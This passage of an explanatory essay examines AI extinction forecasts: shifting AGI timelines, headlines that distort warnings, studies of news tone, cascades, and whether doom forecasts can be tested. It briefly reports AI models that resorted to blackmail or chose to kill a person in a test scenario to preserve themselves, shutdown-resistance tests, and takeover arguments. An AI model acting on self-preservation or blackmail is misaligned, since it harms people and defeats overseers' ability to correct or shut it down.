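The AI Futures Project also published each man's past forecasts of the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. They use AGI to mean, roughly, AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all mental work. Some of the older figures are approximate because Lifland worked them out from partial forecasts.

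| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between the publication of *AI 2027* and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI became about two and a half years later, and Lifland's about three and a half. A reader who compared the 2027 in the title with Lifland's new median of 2035 would wrongly conclude that one person had pushed his forecast back by eight years. These delays were also small compared with the earlier change in Kokotajlo's median, which moved closer by more than forty years between 2018 and the end of 2022.

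No headline included Lifland's reasons for changing his forecast, though a newspaper reader would want to know whether a new date reflects new evidence or the influence of people around the forecaster. Lifland shortened his forecast in 2022 because AI had improved on mathematics and general-knowledge tests much faster than he expected. In July 2025 he lengthened it after correcting errors in the model. But he attributes a three-year change in 2024 at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had discounted such people's views because those who work on AI safety tend to be the ones who expect AGI soon.

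The authors accept some of the blame. They admit that they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently, and they have changed the website so that it opens with Kokotajlo's settings. They could also have admitted that the year in their own title was the first misleading date. When they published the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but the title *AI 2031* would probably have attracted less attention. They updated their forecasts again in April 2026, so the January figures are no longer the latest.

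### Jacob Coxon's sentence

Clifford and Kokotajlo gave dates for what AI would be able to do, but headlines presented them as dates for the disaster. Jacob Coxon's date, "by the end of the decade", was for the disaster itself. Within a day, some newsrooms had confused it with the period in Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade", which ends about six years later.

Many journalists reported the warnings accurately. The full headline of *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) keeps Coxon's phrase intact. AFP's story, which The New Indian Express ran as *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), attributes the 10% estimate to Hubinger. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), from a local San Francisco site, leads with Hubinger's estimate and keeps his ten-year timeframe, omitting only the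 "more than" before 10%.

Elsewhere the date changed in both directions:

- Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, has "Within a Decade" inside the quotation marks, although Coxon did not write it. His real sentence is in the second paragraph.
- The year is 2036 in Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*. This is probably Hubinger's ten years counted from 2026 and credited to Coxon. Coxon was not a safety researcher either, since he worked on pretraining.
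- Italiano (2026), in *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears*, turned the end of the decade into 2030, as many others did, and "could" into "can".
- Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, joined Hubinger's probability to Coxon's date.

The last of these created a forecast that nobody had made. At a steady rate, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, but a 10% chance between September 2026 and the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year. The headline more than doubled Hubinger's minimum annual risk and attributed the result to somebody who had given no number. Chen's summary under the headline attributes both statements correctly.

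Some editors left out the year. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill"* has no date, and the headline of Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) has the vague phrase "Very Soon" instead.

These headlines aren't a random sample, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The changes to "within a decade" and 2036 both made Coxon's warning milder, so newsrooms don't always exaggerate. Confusion between two similar phrases explains these changes better than a wish to scare people.

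Even careful headlines changed Coxon's sentence in a subtler way. He was reporting what his colleagues believe, but most headlines presented the sentence as his own warning about the world. Coxon worked at both companies, so he can say what people there think, but whether they are right is a separate question. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, complains in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that the media too rarely separate the two. His own headline, which ends with "by 2030", also simplifies. It rejects the claim that AI will kill everyone by then, whereas Coxon had written that AI could.

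In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist and science communicator Davila Montenegro (2026) also worries about the word "could". He objects to the way repetition turns a warning about a possible outcome into a date. He points out that a forecast of dangerous AI by 2030 is not a forecast of extinction by 2030. For extinction, someone would also have to deploy the AI, and it would have to defeat the safeguards and then kill everybody, all before the deadline. Each step needs its own argument, and he adds that one cannot simply multiply guessed probabilities for the steps, because they may depend on each other. For example, an AI clever enough to defeat its safeguards is probably also better at the next step.

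### Counting the fear in headlines

Researchers have tried to measure the tone of AI coverage as a whole, which a few striking cases cannot show, by collecting and scoring thousands of headlines.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), from the University of Malaga, covers 1,682 headlines in ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. The headlines run from June 2022 to May 2023, six months on either side of the launch of ChatGPT.

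The researchers wanted to measure "AI anxiety", their term for the unease that comes from presenting AI as an alien force that acts independently of people. They recorded features such as whether AI was the grammatical subject of the headline, whether its verb described a human action, and the number of question marks and of words about the future or uncertainty. A language model checked for four kinds of bad outcome, including a machine uprising. The researchers dropped five features that fitted poorly with the rest. They combined the other nine using principal component analysis, which reduces overlapping measurements to a few composite ones, and scaled the total from 0 to 10.

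The number of AI headlines rose from 273 in the six months before ChatGPT to 1,409 in the six months after. Negative headlines became 59% more common and positive ones 26% less common. The anxiety index rose by about 11% overall, but it rose 61% in the regional papers and fell 7% in national ones such as the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. Although the average headline in the national papers became slightly less anxious, their readers almost certainly saw a greater number of anxious headlines than before because there was so much more coverage.

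The index is rough. Its reliability score, which shows how far the nine features measure the same thing, was 0.587, below the usual minimum of 0.7. The definition of anxiety is a bigger problem for anyone interested in extinction warnings. The researchers treat anxiety as a mistaken picture of AI, and their main example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's statement that AI might destroy our civilisation. A newspaper that accurately reported Geoffrey Hinton's opinion could therefore score as anxious. The study period is also badly timed, because it ends on 31 May 2023, at about the time of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and five days before Clifford's interview.

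*Fear of Artificial Intelligence* is a much larger study, covering nearly 70,000 headlines from Google News. It counts words and phrases, uses language models to sort headlines by topic and sentiment, and relies on human experts to look for themes. It concludes that AI headlines contain an "unreasonable level of emotional negativity" and language that causes fear.

Counting headlines can show how many are frightening, but whether that is too many depends on how dangerous AI is. The paper assumes an answer from the start. Its introduction compares AI to a mathematics textbook, which people can use for good or ill but which is "not by itself dangerous". That is roughly Yann LeCun's position, and Hinton would reject it because a textbook, unlike AI, has no subgoals. If Hinton is right, the same headlines might show that the press was not worried enough.

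They also compare frightening headlines to a pinch of cyanide in a large bowl of rice, which is a tiny share of the meal but still kills. They may well be right, since one headline about extinction probably stays with a reader longer than twenty about office software. But if a small dose can have a large effect, we can't tell much about how afraid readers will be by counting the percentage of frightening headlines.

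Researchers also disagree about whether AI coverage is mainly negative. Several earlier studies reviewed in *An Alien in the Newsroom* found that it was mostly positive, partly because so much of it repeats what technology companies say about their products. The literature review in *Fear of Artificial Intelligence* reports that articles often tempered or contradicted their own headlines. When an article included the claim that AI threatens humanity, usually in a quotation from a prominent person in the industry, the writer nearly always went on to dispute it. This finding fits the Clifford and Coxon cases better than any overall score for tone.

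The oldest way to score tone is a word list. A researcher gives each word a value, such as −3 for "kill" and +2 for "help", and a program adds up the values in each headline. This is fast and works tolerably for product reviews, but it goes wrong with warnings about catastrophe:

- "AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030" contains "kill" and can score as negative, although Marcus wrote it to reassure people.
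- "Delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" contains "destruction", although a later disaster is better news than an earlier one.
- "AI could kill us by 2030" and "AI could kill us by 2130" get the same score, because a year has no emotional value.

Both studies used language models, which handle "not" much better than word lists do. But even a good tone score would miss nearly everything that happened to Coxon's sentence, because "by the end of the decade", "within a decade" and "by 2036" are equally grim. Counting words about the future doesn't help much either, since a writer can use "will" and "soon" for something four years away or forty. To measure what newsrooms do to dates, someone would have to record the event, probability, time horizon, condition and speaker in each original statement, then check which of them reached the headline unchanged.

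### Why one warning spreads and a similar one does not

Newsrooms also choose which warnings to cover, and they increasingly follow what is already spreading online. Coxon's resignation got 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's, and the gap with Mrinank Sharma's was even wider. But too much else had changed to tell from these totals how much the date in the warning contributed.

The first post in Coxon's thread gives no date. The third, which contains the phrase about the end of the decade, had 24.1 million views on X when Zeteo copied it on 10 September. By then the first had passed 100 million, more than four times as many. Later posts in a thread always lose readers, so the gap does not prove that people were indifferent to the date, but it is a small sign that the date did not start the rush of views. Many people who know the date probably got it from headlines.

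Nathan Lambert's explanation, in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), is that "fear sells". He argues that fear is the simplest story and the one people cannot look away from. This must be part of the explanation, but Sharma's "the world is in peril" was frightening too, and relatively few people saw it. Lambert also notes a coincidence connecting the year's two best-known dates. Kokotajlo's interview with Joe Rogan, one of the most popular podcasters in the world, came out on the same day as Coxon's thread.

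Seniority doesn't explain it either. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government in an open letter to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, as Lichtenberg points out. The letter was better evidence of what experts think than one 27-year-old's resignation, but the resignation drew the stronger political response.

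Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of availability cascades explains how this can happen. Repetition makes a danger seem more likely because people judge likelihood partly by how easily an example comes to mind. The process continues because some people lack information of their own and assume that so many others must know something, while others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid looking foolish or callous.

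Economists have a simple model of the first motive, called an information cascade. Suppose a warning is as likely to be true as false, and each person has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. People give their verdicts in turn, seeing the earlier verdicts but not the hints behind them. If the evidence is tied, they trust their own hint. Once the first two people agree, a third person whose hint points the other way has two hints against one and sensibly goes along with them, as does everyone after that.

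The first two people are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next pair starts again. The crowd therefore ends up wrong 0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%, of the time. That is better than one person's 30%, but it does not improve as the crowd grows, because people who join later add no evidence to that of the first pair to agree. This happens even though everyone behaves rationally.

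Real readers are less predictable than those in the model, but it shows why so much depends on how a cascade starts. Lichtenberg mentions the timing of an algorithm, or which accounts happened to repost first. With slightly different luck, Sharma's post, which gave no date, might have become the best-known warning of 2026.

The blogger paddo prefers the term "preference cascade", which he takes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. In a preference cascade, people who have been hiding a belief speak up once they see that others share it. Coxon had claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and "express fear privately", and the replies by Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers seemed to confirm this. Williamson reports that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said he had resigned in June over similar concerns. His departure had drawn far less attention.

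In an information cascade, people copy earlier speakers, so their statements add no evidence, whereas in a preference cascade they reveal opinions they already held. The insiders' replies look like a preference cascade, although colleagues at one company will have influenced one another long before September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is a useful check because he works for a competitor. paddo lists his call for "extreme caution" among the responses to Coxon, but Maxwell dates it to earlier in the week. If Maxwell is right, Pachocki was not following Coxon, which makes his statement better evidence.

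Most people who shared the thread had no inside knowledge to reveal, so the copying model fits them better. Doubts about the thread spread less widely. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". When *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduced both posts, Bremmer's had 20,300 views and Coxon's had 169 million. Bremmer's reply was also unreliable, because it left out Coxon's longer stay at OpenAI.

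## Can a dated warning be proved wrong, and what happens when the date passes?

Strictly speaking, Jacob Coxon won't have been wrong if humanity reaches 2031 unharmed, though many people will say he was. He reported a belief that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. A driver who speeds through a red light and hits nobody could still have killed someone. To refute the "could", a critic would have to show that the disaster was never possible, not just that it didn't happen.

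Warnings without a date are hard to refute for another reason. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The prediction will be plainly wrong if someone builds it that way and people survive, but years without a catastrophe before then don't count against it.

A warning with a very distant date can still be proved wrong, but not in time to discredit the speaker. The press attached a hundred-year window to Roman Yampolskiy's forecast. That window ends in 2124, so today's readers can't use the result to decide whether to trust him.

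People can see a forecast of human extinction fail, but nobody would be left to see it come true. Survivors can always say truthfully that every past prediction of extinction was wrong, even if their world was very dangerous and they were lucky, so this record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. An AI takeover that leaves people alive is different, because they could confirm that the forecast was right.

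Yudkowsky couldn't collect on a bet that the world would end, so Bryan Caplan, who took the other side, paid him first. Ignoring interest, receiving $100 now and repaying $200 in 2030 if the world still exists breaks even for someone who thinks there is a 50% chance it will end by then. People also bet for fun or to make a point, so Yudkowsky's real estimate may not have been 50%.

### How much does a quiet year prove?

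A single outcome cannot refute a probability other than 0% or 100%, but it can make one forecaster more believable than another. Suppose Ana gives catastrophe by the end of 2030 a 50% chance and Ben gives it 1%. Ana then gives no catastrophe a 50% chance, and Ben gives it 99%. If the date passes without a catastrophe, a reader should multiply the odds favoring Ana's estimate over Ben's by 0.50/0.99, which roughly halves them. A reader who had thought the two estimates equally credible should now give Ana's about a one in three chance of being the better one.

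The result is very different if, in 2026, Ana says 10% by 2100 and Ben says 1%. If the yearly risk is constant over those 74 years, the chance of ten years without the event is 0.9^(10/74), or 98.6%, on Ana's estimate and 0.99^(10/74), or 99.9%, on Ben's. Ten such years therefore lower the odds that Ana's estimate is right rather than Ben's by only about 1.3%.

| Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast | Quiet period | Fall in the odds on Ana's estimate |
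|---|---|---|---|
| 50% by the end of 2030 | 1% by the end of 2030 | Until the end of 2030 | About 50% |
| 10% within 10 years | 1% within 10 years | 10 years | 9% |
| 10% by 2100 | 1% by 2100 | 10 years | 1.3% |
| 10% by 2100 | 1% by 2100 | Until 2100 | 9% |
| 99.9% within 100 years | 1% within 100 years | 10 years | About 50% |

How well a forecast can be tested depends on its probability as well as its date. Evan Hubinger gave a probability of more than 10% within ten years. If he meant only slightly more, the absence of a catastrophe by 2036 would barely distinguish his forecast from a colleague's 1%. Nikola Jurkovic gave a 50% chance by 2030, so getting through 2030 without a catastrophe would be much stronger evidence against his forecast. Yampolskiy's 99.9% can also be tested well before its distant date, because a steady risk that high would usually produce a catastrophe within a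 few decades.

The rows that compare ten quiet years with a much longer forecast assume that the risk is the same every year, which is necessary to calculate the risk for part of a long period. If there is no danger until somebody builds superintelligence, quiet years before then provide evidence about how soon it will arrive, but almost none about whether it would be lethal.

Conditions make a dated warning even harder to test. Jurkovic's 50% applies only without "a substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments or companies do slow down and 2030 passes without the event he forecast, he won't have been proved wrong, because his forecast didn't cover that case. The public may not see the difference between a warning that people heeded and one that was false from the start.

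People alive in 2031 can sensibly lower their trust in a 50% forecast because they survived. One objection is that they can learn nothing from their survival, since only survivors can look back. The philosopher John Leslie answered this with a story about a firing squad. A prisoner who finds himself alive after fifty marksmen have fired should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death.

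### The record of AI forecasts

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, but many people have predicted when human-level AI would arrive. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines 95 of these predictions made since 1950. Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between the predicted dates were common.

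According to an old joke, human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Such a date makes a researcher's work sound relevant now, but the researcher may well have retired before anyone can check the prediction. The data give the joke some support, since 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and their time horizons were similar to those of the others. That comparison is slightly unfair, because a prediction made in 1970 for 2050 had not yet had time to fail.

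The most striking conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this rested on a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had apparently read a column recording how each person reached a prediction as if it recorded whether the person was an expert. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert.

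When Armstrong sorted the predictors again, the groups no longer looked alike. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% had predicted human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. The groups were small and the pattern does not show which one is right, but it fits the suspicion that people who choose to work on AGI are the ones who expect it soon.

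Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, later examined five well-known cases, including the claims made for the first AI conference at Dartmouth College and Kurzweil's forecasts. Their study did not depend on sorting people into experts and non-experts, but it was also critical of the field. They concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

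Another popular theory is that forecasters choose dates just within their own lifetimes. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Pattie Maes of MIT had collected public predictions that people would copy their minds into computers, and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. The two reportedly matched in every case, so each predictor could expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from death. Nobody kept the data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*.

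The law does not hold for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. Under the law, older people should also predict a shorter wait, because they have less time left, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted waiting time. Kelly's own smaller search supported only the weaker claim that many people expect AI within their lifetimes.

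Wishful thinking may still affect predictions of technologies that would save the predictor's life. It is a poor explanation for warnings of extinction, because extinction would mean an earlier death for the person giving the warning. If the dates in those warnings are biased, the cause is probably something else, such as the influence of colleagues' opinions or the attention that a near date attracts.

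### What a forecasting tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, was a more careful attempt to find out whose forecasts deserve trust. Its 169 participants included "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events, and specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate and disease. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The organisers hoped that accuracy on questions about the next few years would show whom to believe about the rest of the century.

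By 2025, 38 questions had answers, and the participants had badly underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
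| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results are much stronger evidence than ten quiet years. The Olympiad result alone favours the specialists' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by nearly four to one (8.6 ÷ 2.3). Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to one, but that assumes the results are independent. A general surge in language models helped to produce all of them, so the true ratio must be well below 65 to one, though it still clearly favours the specialists.

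Being right about the speed of AI does not make the specialists right about its danger. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 was 3%, against 0.38% for the superforecasters. Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example, and the specialists more so. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

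Contrary to the organisers' main hope, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with how much danger they saw by 2100. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two crude methods, which were to assume no change and to extend the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but not reliably more accurate than extending the trend.

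The next large batch of forecasts is due to be checked in 2030. One of the questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the specialists at 9%. If he does, that would again favour the specialists on timing, but it would again leave open what happens after AGI arrives.

### Are the arguments for doom unfalsifiable?

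In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of having a theory that no observation could contradict, which they consider a more serious problem than a shortage of results. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that present training methods produce AI with strange preferences, and that such AI will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they think a good theory should also predict something about today's systems. Millions of people use AI every day, and almost none of them find it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers train chatbots to seem friendly, so a chatbot would seem friendly whatever it wanted. Barnett and colleagues answer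 that a coworker who brings cookies to the office might likewise be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

The cookie example is less convincing than it looks. People trust the colleague because they have long experience of human beings, who often share food and very rarely poison it. Nobody has comparable experience of AI that could overpower its makers. The essay's two complaints are also inconsistent, because friendly chatbots can't count against the theory if no observation could contradict it. If they do count against it, the real complaint is that the theory's supporters won't accept the evidence.

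That complaint has some force. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about the danger long before language models existed, but according to Barnett and colleagues, they did not foresee that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly. When the systems turned out that way, Yudkowsky and Soares said their theory had always allowed for it. A theory deserves less credit if it can fit every result after the event than if it made a risky prediction beforehand.

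The two sides even disagree about which results support the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI behaving badly as evidence of alien drives, including models that resorted to blackmail and others that chose to kill a person in an invented scenario to save themselves. Barnett and colleagues point out that blackmail and self-preservation are human behaviors, so a model could have learned them from human writing. Neither side said in advance what would distinguish an alien motive from a human one, so the cases can't settle the disagreement.

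Laboratory tests of whether AI models accept shutdown bear on a different part of the case for doom. Geoffrey Hinton's argument implies that an AI agent with almost any goal will have reason to avoid being switched off. The tests could have contradicted this, since the models might have accepted shutdown every time. For any grand claim about AI, Armstrong and Sotala recommend finding a part that observation could contradict, even if it is weaker than the original claim, and testing that.

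Forecasts of when AI will gain certain abilities can also be tested. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a simple model of how AI might take over AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes the model's eight inputs, which include the growth of computing power and the share of research tasks that AI can already do. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. If neither happens and people are still doing most AI research in 2036, he will have been wrong, and forecasts of an early takeover will have lost much of their support.

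Kwa would like to check his model against the past, but says this is probably not feasible because AI did very little AI research before 2025. He also says that many of the model's inputs are educated guesses.

Tests like these separate people who expect powerful AI soon from people who don't, but they do much less to separate Yudkowsky from an optimist who expects equally powerful AI and thinks it will turn out well. The two would predict nearly the same events until AI became strong enough to take control, so the optimist's confidence is as untested as Yudkowsky's.

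The main disagreement is about what happens just before that point. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can correct their mistakes while AI is too weak to kill everyone, but that AI then crosses a sharp line, after which the first serious mistake is fatal. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI can sometimes resist control but cannot conquer the world. They compare such AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not wipe out humanity. During that period, people could watch AI misbehave and fix it, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

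If the middle period exists, the theory of doom is testable, and its critics should expect good evidence fairly soon. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 may be an early example of such evidence. Optimists can call it a fault that engineers found in time to correct, and pessimists proof that AI agents do things nobody intended. To learn more from the next case, both sides would have to write down their predictions beforehand.

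A claim that is hard to test may still be true. A prediction that an asteroid will hit Earth in the year 3000 is either true or false, even though nobody alive today can check it. But without a test, it is harder to justify being confident either way. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9% and Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% both need far more support than an estimate of 10% does.

### Should governments use the probabilities?

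Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a narrower argument in July 2024. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they do not object to researchers making such forecasts. They object to governments relying on them, above all to restrict the development of AI. A democratic government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, they argue, and "an expert said 10%" is not one. A forecaster could try to justify the number in several ways, and in their view each of them fails for extinction by AI:

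- **Counting past cases.** In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat the sum, as Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out. Insurers price car accidents in the same way. But there are no past cases of superintelligence, and the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution tells us little about whether people could control one.
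- **Calculating from a theory.** Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have seen thousands of small impacts. They can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones, and physics tells them roughly how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory covers AI, whose danger depends on future inventions and on what governments do.
- **Trusting good forecasters.** A person with an excellent record may deserve trust without giving reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections need not carry over to an event unlike any other.

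AI as Normal Technology also gives a mathematical reason for doubting track records. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events that are one in a million. The second forecaster exaggerates rare dangers enormously, but ordinary scoring gives the two nearly the same result. Rare events make up only a small part of what they predict, and the penalty for saying 1% instead of almost zero is very small each time nothing happens. The paper calculates that, with one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

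That number depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. A test of only rare events would be much quicker. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events that are really one in a million. If the forecast were right, about five would happen, and the chance of none happening would be 0.99^500, or 0.7%. When none does, the exaggeration is obvious. Tournaments could catch people who habitually inflate small risks, but they couldn't show that someone who judges earthquakes and bank failures well also judges superintelligence well, so the problem of missing past cases remains.

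Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. Scoring rules may also raise estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens loses infinitely many points, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

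Later results have weakened one part of their argument. They wrote that anyone who did use the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters' to the specialists', because earlier research had found trained forecasters more accurate. When the first answers came in, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters had done worse on AI. This removes the reason for favouring the superforecasters' 0.38% over the specialists' 3%, though it does not show that the 3% is right.

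A reader's comment on the essay identified another weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk, and the reader asked how they can know that if nobody can estimate it. Their answer is that whoever wants to restrict freedom must supply the proof. This is a reasonable political principle, but someone who thinks everybody's life is at stake may put the burden of proof on the developers instead.

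Narayanan and Kapoor's best point is that experts turn a vague fear into a precise number, and officials then turn the number back into a vague feeling, often a different one. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her p(doom) of 15% as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times smaller. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University also finds little evidence behind these estimates, and in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) he recommends other ways for officials to handle uncertainty.

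### What happens to trust when a date passes?

Some dates have already passed or moved. The two-year period in the headlines about Matt Clifford ended in June 2025, and *AI 2027* kept its year after Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved later. His co-author Eli Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. But neither date was a prediction that everyone would be dead by then. The worry is that if dates for the catastrophe itself begin to pass, people will ignore a later warning that is true, like the villagers in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

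Studies of weather warnings give mixed evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where more of the earlier warnings had been false alarms, which suggests that residents had learned to ignore warnings. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people on the Carolina coast after two hurricane threats in 1996 and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether they evacuated the next time.

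A warning can be justified even if it turns out to be a false alarm. If a town evacuates whenever the chance of a destructive storm reaches 10%, up to nine in ten evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary, but the policy may still save lives. Residents can learn this from experience because storms come every year and sometimes hit. People can't learn the same about extinction warnings, because they would only live to see the false alarms.

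The most famous study of a missed doomsday suggested that a failed prediction makes believers more committed. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under cover. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when no flood came, Martin announced that the group's goodness had persuaded God to cancel it, and her followers began seeking converts. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people who find that their beliefs conflict with the facts may reinterpret the facts.

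In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) examined newly opened archives and concluded that the original book's central story is false. According to Kelly, the group had been seeking converts well before the date and broke up soon after it, and Martin took back her prophecy. The researchers had also interfered with the group by inventing psychic messages. Riecken, one of the researchers, posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax.

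Other studies mostly support Kelly's version. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group after its predicted apocalypse failed to occur in the early 1960s saw no burst of recruiting. A Baha'i group shrank and lost enthusiasm after its own prediction failed, and failed dates reduced recruitment by Jehovah's Witnesses. Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* helped establish the older view that religious groups usually survive such failures by reinterpreting them. Kelly replies that scholars overlook the groups that vanish. He says that of the five groups Melton lists as survivors, two fell apart at once, one lost many members and one can't be traced.

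However, people can give up a date and keep the fear behind it. Melton's article opens with a message about great winds and raging floods, dated 1985 and credited to "Mrs. Keech", the name Festinger and his colleagues had given Martin. She was apparently still issuing warnings thirty years after the flood she had predicted failed to arrive.

These cases are only a rough guide to AI. Martin's followers had risked their reputations on the flood, and one had lost his job over it, while most people who read about Coxon had risked nothing. Martin was also certain that the flood would come. Jurkovic gave even odds, so he would not be surprised to be alive and free in 2031, and Hubinger may have thought survival much more likely than not. It would be a mistake to call either of them a failed prophet then, but many people probably will, because they read the warnings in headlines without the probabilities.

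Climate change is a closer comparison, since scientists make the forecasts and newspapers turn them into deadlines. In October 2018 the United Nations' climate panel reported that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. Headlines soon announced that the world had twelve years to prevent a catastrophe, which gave the public only the earliest year of that range. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) explain that officials had defined "dangerous" climate change as a temperature, researchers turned the temperature into an amount of carbon, and others turned the carbon into years remaining.

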